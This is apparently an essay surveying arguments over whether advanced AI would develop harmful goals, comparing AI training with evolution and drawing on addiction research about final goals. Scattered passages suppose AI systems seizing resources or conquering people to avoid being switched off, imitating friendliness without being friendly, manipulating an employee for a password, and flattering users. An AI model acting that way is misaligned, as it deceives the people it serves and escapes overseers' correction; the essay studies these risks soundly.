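The agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and the one that is hard to please prefers the second. Nobody can say which option an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. If it could bring about almost any outcome, it would do well whatever its goal was. The prediction is therefore weakest for systems with modest abilities and limited opportunities, and strongest for the kind of superintelligence that worries Bostrom.

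### Limited goals and many goals

A sceptic could propose giving machines goals that they can finish. Bostrom considers a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recount them forever. But he adds that this would happen only if the machine gave up nothing it cared about by checking. If it were already 99.9% sure of success, more checking could raise its chance by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would stop if it cared even slightly about the resources it was using. Limited goals can therefore offer protection, provided designers can make the machine care about the resources it uses.

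Another suggestion is to give machines many goals. Heylighen argues that competing values keep one another in check, and that humans are adaptable because they have so many. Russell replies in the debate with Pinker that any number of goals still amounts to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave out things people care about. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will tend to push anything the list omits to an extreme if doing so helps it achieve something on the list.

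A machine's many goals therefore protect people only if some of those goals give it a reason not to harm them. Thorstad's other goals give him reasons to stay out of the bank. A machine that wanted paperclips, staples and ring binders would have three goals, but none of them would give it a reason to spare anyone.

His example also depends on human scruples. If greed is a product of primate evolution, so are sympathy and a sense of fairness, and a sceptic who expects machines to lack greed cannot assume that they will have the other two. Thorstad does give a reason to expect some restraint. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused on moral grounds. But this is Heylighen's argument about learning from text again, and a refusal in conversation is limited evidence of how a system would act if it had the power to do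 this.

### The bug-eyed monster

Yudkowsky's example of the bug-eyed monster on old magazine covers applies to both kinds of expectation. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he doubts that the artists reasoned that an alien would desire a woman. They probably never considered the alien's mind. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and so assumed the monster would want her. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy.

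Someone who finds power desirable may assume that any clever being would want it, which is the error Pinker attributes to people who predict that machines will try to conquer us. Someone who finds suffering terrible may likewise assume that any clever being would want to relieve it. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise this second assumption on the If Anyone Builds It website, using curiosity as their main example. People investigate strange things partly because they enjoy it, and they often learn something useful. A machine could do the same work by estimating how valuable new information might be. It would have no more reason to give itself a love of discovery than a driver has to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of friendship, honour and most other human feelings, although they allow that language models might come to value some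 useful strategies for their own sake.

This reasoning also applies to ambition, but the consequences are different. Ambition helps people acquire things, but a machine can acquire them by calculation alone, and it still takes them from someone. Kindness helps people keep partners, whereas a machine that cooperates only by calculation will stop when it no longer benefits. The lack of human drives would still have some advantages, because such a machine would not want revenge, enjoy humiliating anyone, or continue a war out of pride.

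The comparison with an alien can also mislead, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, while the monster on the magazine cover has no connection with human culture. The models may or may not have human motives, and the fact that they did not evolve is not enough to rule this out.

### Which human pursuits could carry over

Of the four pursuits in the argument from human aims, seeking money could most easily apply to machines, because a machine that can pay for computers, electricity and human help can do more towards almost any goal. It would not need to care about status to seek money, and it might stop once more money no longer helped.

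Conquest could follow by the same route without any desire for glory, but under narrower conditions. The machine would have to find that people controlled something it needed or might switch it off, expect to win, and value nothing that would hold it back. Conquest could also arise from competition among Heylighen's self-copying agents, which could produce something closer to the human drive.

Religious devotion has no comparable general use, but obedience could carry over to machines because developers deliberately train them to obey. An obedient machine might resemble a believer who refuses treatment for a sick child because a preacher ordered it. The harm would come from whoever gave the instructions, or from the machine's tendency to agree with them. Heylighen mentions chatbots that have encouraged users' delusions.

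Sexual desire is the least likely of the four to carry over to machines, because a machine can be copied without a mate. A language model might imitate desire because so much human writing is about it. A machine could also exploit people's desires without having any itself, for example by flirting with an employee to get a password.

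## The view that humans show how a training process shapes goals

Even if machines never acquire human drives, we may learn something about machines from how people acquired theirs. Natural selection produced people without anyone deciding what they would want. AI developers do have aims, but they can't type a goal into a modern AI system. They reward or correct its behaviour, and it ends up with whatever goals that process gives it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the history of human wants to forecast the result.

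The argument is about where goals come from, so it does not depend on human aims being bad. A love of music is as good an example as a love of conquest, because natural selection favoured neither for its own sake. Intelligence matters to the argument because understanding natural selection has not changed what people want, and biologists who know what it favours still use contraception.

### Sweetness, sex and fitness

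Natural selection favours genes that spread faster than competing genes. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism's genes spread, through its own offspring and those of its relatives. For most of human history, people who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, and people who liked sex had more children. These wants raised fitness without anyone having to think about fitness. Technology now lets people satisfy the same wants without those results. Artificial sweeteners provide the taste of sugar without the energy, and contraception allows sex without children.

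In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky describes creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and would refuse sweets that harmed their health. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she was too ill to be worth feeding, and would then kill herself. Natural selection could not easily have produced such creatures, because nobody in the ancestral world had the concept of a gene. It could only favour simpler desires that usually increased fitness.

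Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a system trained for one thing may come to want another, and that the difference may not show until the system has new options. In *A lot of people want kids*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an AI that cares about friendliness the way people care about genetic fitness. They expect it to invent the equivalent of birth control, which would satisfy its own version of friendliness but be worthless to humans. For example, an AI that liked grateful messages might generate them itself.

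In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this argument, a pessimistic character says that evolution comes up so often because it is the only known case in which an outer process of repeated adjustment has produced a general intelligence. That is a good reason to study evolution, but we cannot tell from one case how often such a process goes wrong.

### Matching evolution to training

The argument depends on which parts of evolution correspond to which parts of AI training. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. After each batch of examples, gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

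The table compares the usual matching, which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, with that of Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who thinks evolution is a poor guide to AI.

| In human history | Usual matching | Pope's matching |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | A search for better learning systems |
| Genome | Trained weights | Network design, starting weights and learning rule |
| Inborn drives, such as a taste for sugar | Learned goals | Built-in rewards |
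| Learning during a lifetime | A minor part of the story | Gradient descent |
| An adult's values | Learned goals at work in new conditions | Learned goals |
| Life in the modern world | Use after training | A new training run on different data |

Steven Byrnes, answering CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), connects this dispute to an older one about human nature. He thinks evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its system of rewards. Another school, which includes Pinker, gives learning a smaller role, and Byrnes places Yudkowsky and Soares closer to it.

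Each matching fits some human wants better than others. Newborn babies like sweet tastes, which supports the usual matching. Nobody is born wanting to obey a particular preacher, so religious obedience fits Pope's matching better.

### How far people have strayed from fitness

Many people want children very much, which suggests that natural selection did give humans a goal close to genetic fitness. Soares replies with two hypothetical offers. The first would replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. The second would kill the person immediately and use their atoms in a machine that would spread their genes more effectively. An agent that cared only about fitness would accept both offers, but most people would refuse them.

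Everyday behaviour also suggests that people don't mainly aim to spread their genes. Yudkowsky and Soares note on If Anyone Builds It that sperm banks have to pay their donors, although donating is one of the easiest ways for a man to spread his genes. Few tyrants have used their power to have thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from about three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

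They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a child's DNA with other molecular machinery and prevents every illness. They expect parents to welcome it, which would show that people love their children and not their genes. *The evolution argument sucks* (2026), by the writer peralice, weakens this example by pointing out that natural selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. An organism that made useless extra copies of its DNA in every cell would be no fitter. If the treated children could pass on their parents' traits through the new machinery, their parents would still succeed by natural selection's standard. The sperm bank example avoids this problem because a donor's children inherit his traits in the ordinary way.

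Jacob Cannell thinks all these examples miss the overall result. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that humans are a spectacular success by evolution's standard, with a population more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. If intelligence tended to turn creatures' desires away from reproduction, Cannell would expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out because they stopped breeding, but nobody has found any. He adds that some people, such as nobles obsessed with their bloodlines, consciously want descendants, and that their genes would spread if other drives stopped leading people to reproduce.

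A critic answered in the comments that natural selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their total number of copies. Suppose couples have four children on average, so that the population doubles every generation. A couple with three children more than replaces itself, but its share of the population falls by a quarter. If each copy of a gene helps its carrier slightly but makes everyone a little less fertile, carriers will still outbreed their neighbours and the gene will take over, even if the species then dies out.

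Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species, and that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. The critic objected that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if we can look at an extreme result and then declare that the process was optimizing for it all along.

Cannell's measure is useful against the claim that a mismatch between training and goals must end in total failure, since in this case it has not. But it is less useful for judging whether people's wants match the criterion that produced them. The human population grew through farming and medicine, which people adopted to feed themselves and keep their children alive, and at that time those wants still led to more descendants. Once reliable contraception was widely available, many people used it to have fewer children.

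Natural selection may reverse the fall in birth rates, because people who want more children will tend to have more. That would take many generations, and culture changes faster. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that reproduction constrained culture more when culture changed slowly. Monastic movements, for instance, limited their own size because their members were celibate. Developers can correct an AI system much faster than selection corrects a species, but only while they can still retrain it.

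### Whether natural selection had a target

Kaj Sotala questions whether natural selection was ever optimising people for fitness. He argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait at a particular time. The favoured trait can change. Pale peppered moths were once the best hidden from birds, but when soot blackened English cities, dark moths were better hidden and became common. Pale moths recovered when the air cleared.

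Selection can even reduce a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and gets more water and nutrients. Once all the plants have trunks, they shade one another, spend much of their energy on wood and produce less fruit than the original bushes did.

By contrast, someone who trains a program to classify pictures can keep the criterion fixed. Sotala therefore thinks an AI is more likely than a human to do what its training selected for.

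He also doubts that contraception broke a link that had held until then. People limited their families long before modern contraception, including by infanticide and neglect. Children were a burden to foragers but an asset to farmers, and foragers had smaller families. Modern couples who have one child may be weighing the burdens and benefits much as foragers did. On this reading, people have kept the wants that evolution gave them despite enormous changes in their circumstances, which is weak evidence that an AI's goals would be similarly robust.

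One of readers' two main objections was that the tactics that earn rewards often change in AI training too. When a Go program plays against copies of itself, a tactic that beats weak opponents stops earning rewards once they learn to counter it, just as dark wings stopped helping moths. Sotala answered that what counts as winning in Go stays the same and that the program can aim at it from the start, whereas no early human could have aimed at genetic fitness.

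The other objection was that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. The same reader challenged Sotala to explain why men who understand evolution don't rush to sperm banks, where they could have hundreds of children with little effort. Sotala answered that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured using them.

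That explains the behaviour, but it also describes the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. A powerful AI would have many options it didn't have in training, and its developers would care what it did with them. Old drives can also lead to new actions. People feared death and cared about one another for thousands of years before anyone could eradicate smallpox. Sotala agrees, and adds that ancient people would have cheered to hear of it. Whether an AI's new actions would please its developers depends on whether its drives were good to begin with.

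### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2023) makes the most far-reaching objection, because he thinks evolution is the wrong comparison altogether. He wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* in response to a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many new areas while the training that made them safe fails to keep up. People who expect this "sharp left turn" cite humans, whose abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

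Pope attributes rapid human progress to culture. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In most species, nearly all of this learning is lost when the animal dies, and selection changes the next generation's genes only slightly. Humans used culture to pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers do not throw away learning on this scale, so Pope does not expect a simple trick to produce a similar gain in AI.

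Another reply to Pope, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls parts of this evolutionary history misleading. Other animals also pass on some skills. Chimpanzees, for example, learn from their elders how to crack nuts. This makes the human leap less simple than Pope suggests, but the objection matters more for his account of abilities than for his account of values.

Pope gives a similar explanation of why people don't want fitness. Evolution built a learner, and each person's experiences then trained it. A modern woman who takes the pill is a new learner whose experiences differ from her ancestors', not a learner trained in the ancestral world and then released into this one, so it is no surprise that she behaves differently from them.

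In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that evolution could not have discouraged a love of ice cream, because there was no ice cream in the ancestral world. But developers can penalise unwanted behaviour they find. Their systems also learn about human values during training, whereas early humans had no concept of genetic fitness.

Pope says that to reproduce the human case, developers would have to build an inner learner whose rewards had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to expect their own cars to explode.

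Mowshowitz disputes most of these conditions. He argues that an inner learner can arise without anyone intending it, and that it need not be billions of times more powerful to escape control. If a company with landmine hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, he argues, there would be good reason to worry about carmakers' judgement. He also argues that if values depend so heavily on the details of a learner's experience, developers who keep changing their data and methods have little reason to feel safe.

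His main reply is that if humans had turned out to pursue genetic fitness consciously, people would have taken this as a hopeful sign for AI, so the fact that humans did not must be at least a slightly bad sign. Pope answers that humans would have turned out this way whether or not training generally tends to miss its target, so we cannot learn from the human case whether it does.

Some invented numbers show how both could be right. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely: training usually instils the intended goal, or it usually doesn't (the pessimistic hypothesis). Under the pessimistic hypothesis, the chance that humans would fail to pursue fitness might be 99%. Pope could put that chance at 95% even if training usually instils the intended goal, on the grounds that a genome is too crude to specify such an abstract goal. The fact that humans don't pursue fitness would then raise the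 probability of the pessimistic hypothesis only from 50% to 51%. If humans had pursued fitness, it would have fallen to 17%. But someone who thinks a genome could specify that goal might replace 95% with 50%, and the fact that humans don't pursue fitness would then raise the probability of the pessimistic hypothesis to 66%.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a genome can specify. Peralice supports Pope here, arguing that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something so abstract, whatever environment they grow up in. If so, evolution's failure to instil the goal is very little evidence about what developers can instil, because they adjust the whole network.

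### Whether finer control helps

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use the same point against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Natural selection can influence behaviour only through genes, which contain nothing that an organism learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network, and human learning likewise changes the brain's connections directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore expect what a system learns to follow its training closely. For example, they say that a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral will almost certainly grow up to agree.

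The history of lending is better evidence that training shapes people's beliefs than that it controls what they will do for money. The medieval Church condemned interest, but the Medici and other bankers earned it in disguise through currency exchange. Their upbringing taught them what people considered wrong, and also how to profit from it without appearing to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent has much finer control than evolution, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on If Anyone Builds It, they argue that this makes good values less likely. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so evolution had to rely on simple solutions. Early humans needed to seem like good friends, and the simplest way to achieve this was to make them actually friendly. A handful of genes could not have held a complete guide to when lying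 is safe. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it could produce a system that behaves like a friend without being one.

Both sides therefore start from the same fact and draw opposite conclusions. Finer control helps developers if training includes situations where a real friend and a good imitation would behave differently, but it helps less if both would earn the same rewards throughout. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, and they do not show that imitation is easier to learn than real friendliness.

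The comparison with children has a similar weakness. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks why an AI would not internalise ethical rules as most children do. He wonders whether evolution prepared children to treat punishment as a moral lesson and not just something to avoid. Yudkowsky says this is one of several things that would go wrong, and that getting a few of them right would not be enough. Even if he is too pessimistic, it is fair to say that a child's moral development depends heavily on inborn traits, and that the same upbringing would not give a conscience to an animal without them.

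### Predicting and steering the result

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could have predicted a taste for ice cream from the conditions in which humans evolved. Hanson (2025) objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that their reasoning would apply to any descendants whose values change, including human ones. He argues that if nobody can predict what minds with changed values will want, and most things they could want would lead them to kill weaker beings, then people should fear their own great-grandchildren.

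Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that great-grandchildren, unlike AIs, will inherit human brains and grow up among humans. Hanson thinks this difference is smaller than they believe, because culture makes human desires very flexible. He is right that unpredictability alone does not show that an outcome will be deadly.

The psychologist Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's review, disputes the claim about prediction. He argues that any mind with limited resources needs quick ways to detect that it has achieved something useful, such as finding food. These detectors will check only a few features, so new things that share those features will set them off. This predicts failures such as sweeteners and contraception, and Lieder thinks developers could anticipate similar ones in AI. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that the theory does not predict peacocks' tails, poetry or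 monasteries. Developers may therefore be able to predict that a system will misgeneralise, but not how.

AI developers can also choose what to reward, which makes them more like dog breeders than like natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* points out that breeders control their animals' living conditions and decide which ones reproduce. Over thousands of years, breeders have produced dogs with weaker stress responses than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, since breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear. But human parents can't choose what their children find rewarding, because evolution fixed it, and people can enjoy cruelty and cheating even when their parents would prefer they didn't.

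Breeders still get results they did not want. Many pugs struggle to breathe because breeders selected for flat faces. AI companies have a similar problem when they train assistants to please users and end up with flatterers. Even a well-bred dog might be dangerous as a superintelligence. The essay imagines superintelligent dogs replacing humans with ideal owners who would play with them all day.

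In *The selfish machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry defends a similar comparison, developed with Simon Friederich. An animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and by this test AI systems are still domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. The comparison is reassuring only while people keep that control. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, which reviews Byrnes's ideas, describes the opposite case, in which a designer called Ev sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Evolution becomes a better guide to AI as developers behave more like Ev.

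### Studying how people come to care

Alex Turner and Pope propose that researchers study how each person's brain acquires human values during life, rather than how evolution produced them. Humans are the only general intelligences known to have acquired these values, so some process must produce them, even if nobody yet understands it.

Turner and Pope discuss an old puzzle about how to design an AI that wants to make as many diamonds as possible. Researchers had approached it through idealised agents such as AIXI. Turner and Pope suggest starting with people who care about diamonds, because some chain of causes must have made them care. One objection is that human minds are products of evolution and machines are not. They reply that engineers learned from birds without evolving an aeroplane.

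Pope gave a further reason in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, using the example of copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours almost perfectly but misses the texture and smell of the paint. A painter who copies the work by hand will match the colours less exactly but may reproduce features that nobody thought to record. Since nobody can fully describe human values, Pope thinks it is safer to repeat the process that creates them. He believes AI training already resembles this process. Brains learn mainly by predicting sensory input, with some guidance from rewards, while language models learn by predicting text and then undergo reinforcement learning.

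The proposal makes different predictions from the paperclip story. A simple form of reinforcement learning changes a network's weights according to this rule:

Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, α is the learning rate and G is the total reward that followed an action. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes action *a* more likely in situation *s*. Reward therefore determines how strongly the network repeats what it just did, but nothing in the rule makes reward the network's goal.

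On this account, a machine would acquire many separate wants, each linked to the situations in which training reinforced it. Its values would depend on the order and variety of its experiences, and it might not want the objective its developers wrote down. This fits a maze experiment in which an AI that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there after researchers moved the cheese.

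Such a machine might also come to care about beings much weaker than itself, as some people care about animals. One reader doubted this because people mostly treat animals badly. A vegan replied that even a few people who care about animals for their own sake are worth studying. That is a good reason for research, but it does not show that the process is reliable. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, that people's values vary widely and that an engineer needs a method that gives the same result every time.

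They also argue that human kindness depends on a shortcut that machines lack. Early humans could predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, because their brains were so similar. This may be why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Anyone taking Turner and Pope's approach would need to find out whether concern for others can develop without this shortcut.

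Even the diamond example is awkward because, as another reader pointed out, hardly anyone values diamonds as crystals of carbon. People value them as signs of wealth and love, partly because of advertising. Learning within a lifetime can therefore attach people to a substitute, as evolution did with sweetness. A child who gets praise for helping in the kitchen may come to love cooking, the parent or the praise, and the update rule does not determine which.

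### What the analogy supports

Peralice and Sotala reject most of the evolution argument but accept a modest version of it. They agree that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else, and that the difference can grow when conditions change. The case for this claim hardly depends on evolution. As one of peralice's readers noted, we can't tell from good results in training how a system achieved them, so we can't be sure how it will behave elsewhere.

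Sotala rejects the stronger claim that the human record shows AI will go catastrophically wrong by default. The record cannot show this because it covers only one species, the size of the mismatch depends on how it is measured, and evolution is a much cruder process than gradient descent. Soares distinguishes the claim that people do not maximise fitness from the claim that an AI relating to goodness as people relate to fitness would create a terrible future. He finds the second claim clear but admits that it is less obvious than the first. Like Russell, he argues from the expectation that a powerful agent will push any mismatch to extremes, and birth control only illustrates that argument.

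The analogy is more useful as a guide to when developers should worry. Early humans could not understand what evolution was selecting for, later met options that had never affected their ancestors' survival, and were corrected only over many generations. Language models differ in the first respect, because they can already describe what their developers want. Whether they differ in the other two depends on how people use them. An assistant that a company trains on short conversations and then leaves to run a business unsupervised for a year is closer to the human case than one that the company tests in new situations and retrains when it goes wrong.

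## Whether money, sex, obedience and conquest are final goals

Step 3 of the argument from human aims is that at least some people want money, sex, religious obedience or conquest for its own sake. Pursuing these things can do great harm even when nobody involved has a harmful final goal. This can happen in at least five ways.

### Five other explanations

Someone who pursues money, sex, obedience or conquest may want it as a means to something else. A financier who keeps defrauding pensioners may want other financiers' respect, and would retire if he could keep their respect without the money. But he may want respect for its own sake, which would make respect a final goal.

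The person may have a false belief. A man who works eighty hours a week to buy a bigger house, thinking it will make his children happy, cares about his children but has misjudged what they want.

Weakness of will means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. A politician on the way to meet a lover, for example, may think the affair is a terrible mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, Plato's Socrates denied that anyone can act this way, arguing that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is possible will continue with a worse one. If he was right, the politician has changed his mind by the time he arrives, and weakness of will is a kind of false belief. The modern philosopher Donald Davidson defended the commonsense view that people do act against their better judgement.

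The conduct may also come from a habit or craving that the person disowns. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) retell a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will make her double-fault may become more likely to serve that way, though she does not want to double-fault.

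Finally, people may be in a collective trap, where each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. Suppose two rulers must each decide whether to build an army. If neither does, each country gets a benefit of 3. If both do, each country gets 1, because armies are expensive. If only one does, that ruler's country seizes land and gets 4, while the other country gets 0. A ruler who cares only about their own country does better by building an army, whether the neighbour has no army (4 instead of 3) or has one (1 instead of 0). Two such rulers therefore both build armies, and each country gets 1 instead of 3.

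The trap depends on what the rulers value, though neither has to want a war. If each cared equally about both countries, they would compare the combined benefits. Staying unarmed would then be better whether the neighbour was unarmed (6 against 4) or armed (4 against 2), so there would be no trap.

More intelligence should help people correct false beliefs. It is less likely to help the politician, because he already knows what he ought to do. Cleverer rulers would still arm themselves unless they also found a way to trust each other.

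### Wanting without liking

Cravings are especially hard to distinguish from final goals, because a person may spend years pursuing what they crave, despite serious harm and for no further purpose. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has studied for decades how people and animals can want something without enjoying it.

In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Like human babies, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the parts of the brain thought to produce pleasure. The rats stopped eating, drinking and seeking other rewards, but still licked their lips when experimenters put something sweet in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without appearing to enjoy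 it more. Berridge concluded that dopamine was necessary for wanting but not for liking.

He therefore separates ordinary wanting, which depends on what someone remembers and expects, from a sudden pull towards something, often triggered by a sight or sound associated with it. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes rats that learned to associate a metal lever with a mouthful of water three times saltier than the ocean. They shrank from the lever whenever it appeared. Experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium, so they needed salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and licked it before tasting the salt again. In this case, their craving was a better guide to what they needed than their memory of the salt.

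Animals can also come to crave something harmful. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) used laser light to stimulate neurons in rats' amygdala, a brain region that helps to give things emotional importance. When they paired the stimulation with sugar, the rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine. When they paired it with cocaine, the rats did the reverse. Other rats, stimulated near a metal rod that gave painful electric shocks, touched the rod repeatedly.

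In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the shock experiment to find which neurons were responsible. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. Untreated rats touched the rod about three times on the first day and less than once on the third. Rats whose laser activated neurons with one type of dopamine receptor took about 14 or 15 shocks every day. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, these rats climbed over it and received a shock about ten times in twenty minutes.

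To test whether the rats put up with the shocks only because they enjoyed the laser, Nguyen and Berridge let them switch on the laser by itself. Eleven rats had no interest in doing so, yet they had sought the rod almost as often as the others. But eleven is a small group, and the rats that liked the laser took slightly more shocks, so pleasure may have played some part.

The rats pass the rough test for a final goal because they kept seeking the rod even though it did nothing for them. But when the experimenters turned off the laser on the fourth day, the rats that had received the targeted stimulation touched the rod only about twice. Their pursuit of the rod depended almost entirely on a temporary brain state, and few people would call that a final goal.

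Robinson and Berridge think something similar happens in addiction. In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to anything associated with the drug, and the change can last for years. They cite a ten-year study in which people who became addicted to alcohol said they wanted it more and more, while their enjoyment stayed about the same. They also report that up to 45% of Parkinson's patients taking certain drugs that imitate dopamine may develop strong new urges, in some cases leading to compulsive gambling, shopping or sex.

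Other researchers explain addiction as an attempt to escape withdrawal or as an ingrained habit. Robinson and Berridge reply that people often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, and that habit cannot explain how resourcefully addicts find money and persuade someone to sell them drugs. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents a rival theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. In his theory, genes specify certain rewards as goals, and the same specification produces both the wanting and the pleasure. Some researchers also doubt whether Robinson and Berridge's theory covers drugs such as heroin, as the two acknowledge in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026).

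Even if the theory is only partly right, addicts can use considerable intelligence to get something they no longer enjoy much and may wish they did not want. This is good evidence that planning can serve a foolish desire. The evidence for compulsive gambling and sex comes largely from brain scans and these Parkinson's patients. Nobody has run comparable experiments on conquerors.

### Which desire counts as the goal

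The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed people divided in this way in a 1971 essay. As course notes from Pomona College explain, he distinguished a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have a certain desire. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving to understand it, without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

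Harry Frankfurt imagined three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants a different desire to guide his actions, and Frankfurt thought he could meaningfully say that the force making him take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has never considered whether he wants to be moved by it. Animals and small children are wantons too, but Frankfurt thought that a wanton could also be rational. A machine might therefore plan brilliantly without a view about which of its desires should guide its actions.

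Frankfurt's distinction, applied to the argument from human aims, would exclude a gambler who hates gambling but include a financier who is content to be greedy. One difficulty, raised in the Pomona notes, is why anyone should stop at the second order, since a person might also have desires about their second-order desires.

Another difficulty is that the second-order desire may be worse than the desire it opposes. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although Huck grew up believing that this is theft and that he will go to hell for it. He wishes he were good enough to turn Jim in but can't bring himself to do it. By Frankfurt's standard, the desire to help Jim isn't really Huck's.

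Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self, but Knobe doubts that her wish, a second-order desire, is what matters. People may assign to the true self whichever desire they approve of, such as sobriety in Sandra's case and kindness in Huck's. That standard would be useless here because it would rule out bad true goals by definition.

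Scanlon (2002) argues in *Reasons and Passions* that a desire can belong to someone who rejects it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in which a greedy, envious person behaves perfectly through a huge effort of will. Scanlon thinks the greed still matters in judging this person's character. He also imagines a husband who sincerely cares about his wife's feelings but has to remind himself to consider them. She might reasonably wish he did so spontaneously.

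The division may also change from hour to hour. Robinson and Berridge say that a strong craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". An addict who was unwilling in the morning may be willing in the evening when he passes his dealer's house.

We should count whichever desire is likely to control an intelligent agent's actions if we want to predict what it will do, but the desire people endorse after thinking if we want to find out whether thinking improves their goals. The unwilling addict shows that reaching the right conclusion may not be enough to change what someone does. He does not show that an intelligent person can endorse a foolish goal, because his conclusion about drugs is sensible.

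### Telling a final goal from a mistake

Each of the five explanations predicts that the person would give up the pursuit, or try to, if one thing changed.

| Explanation | What to change | What the person would do |
|---|---|---|
| Means to something else | Provide the other thing in a different way | Stop |
| False belief | Correct the belief | Stop |
| Weakness of will | Offer a way to rule out the act in advance | Accept |
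| Disowned habit or craving | Offer a treatment that removes the urge | Accept |
| Collective trap | Arrange an agreement that everyone can trust | Sign it and keep to it |

An aim that survives all these changes is probably a final goal. Whether reason could still condemn it is a separate question.

The test for a craving is whether the person would choose to be rid of it. It is not enough that a drug or an injury could remove it, because either could remove almost any desire, including love for one's children. A gambler who asks casinos to ban him probably wants to be rid of his urge to gamble, but hardly any parent would take a pill to stop loving a child.

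People's choices are better evidence of what they want than their explanations are. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave them nothing and that they had pressed each equally often, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

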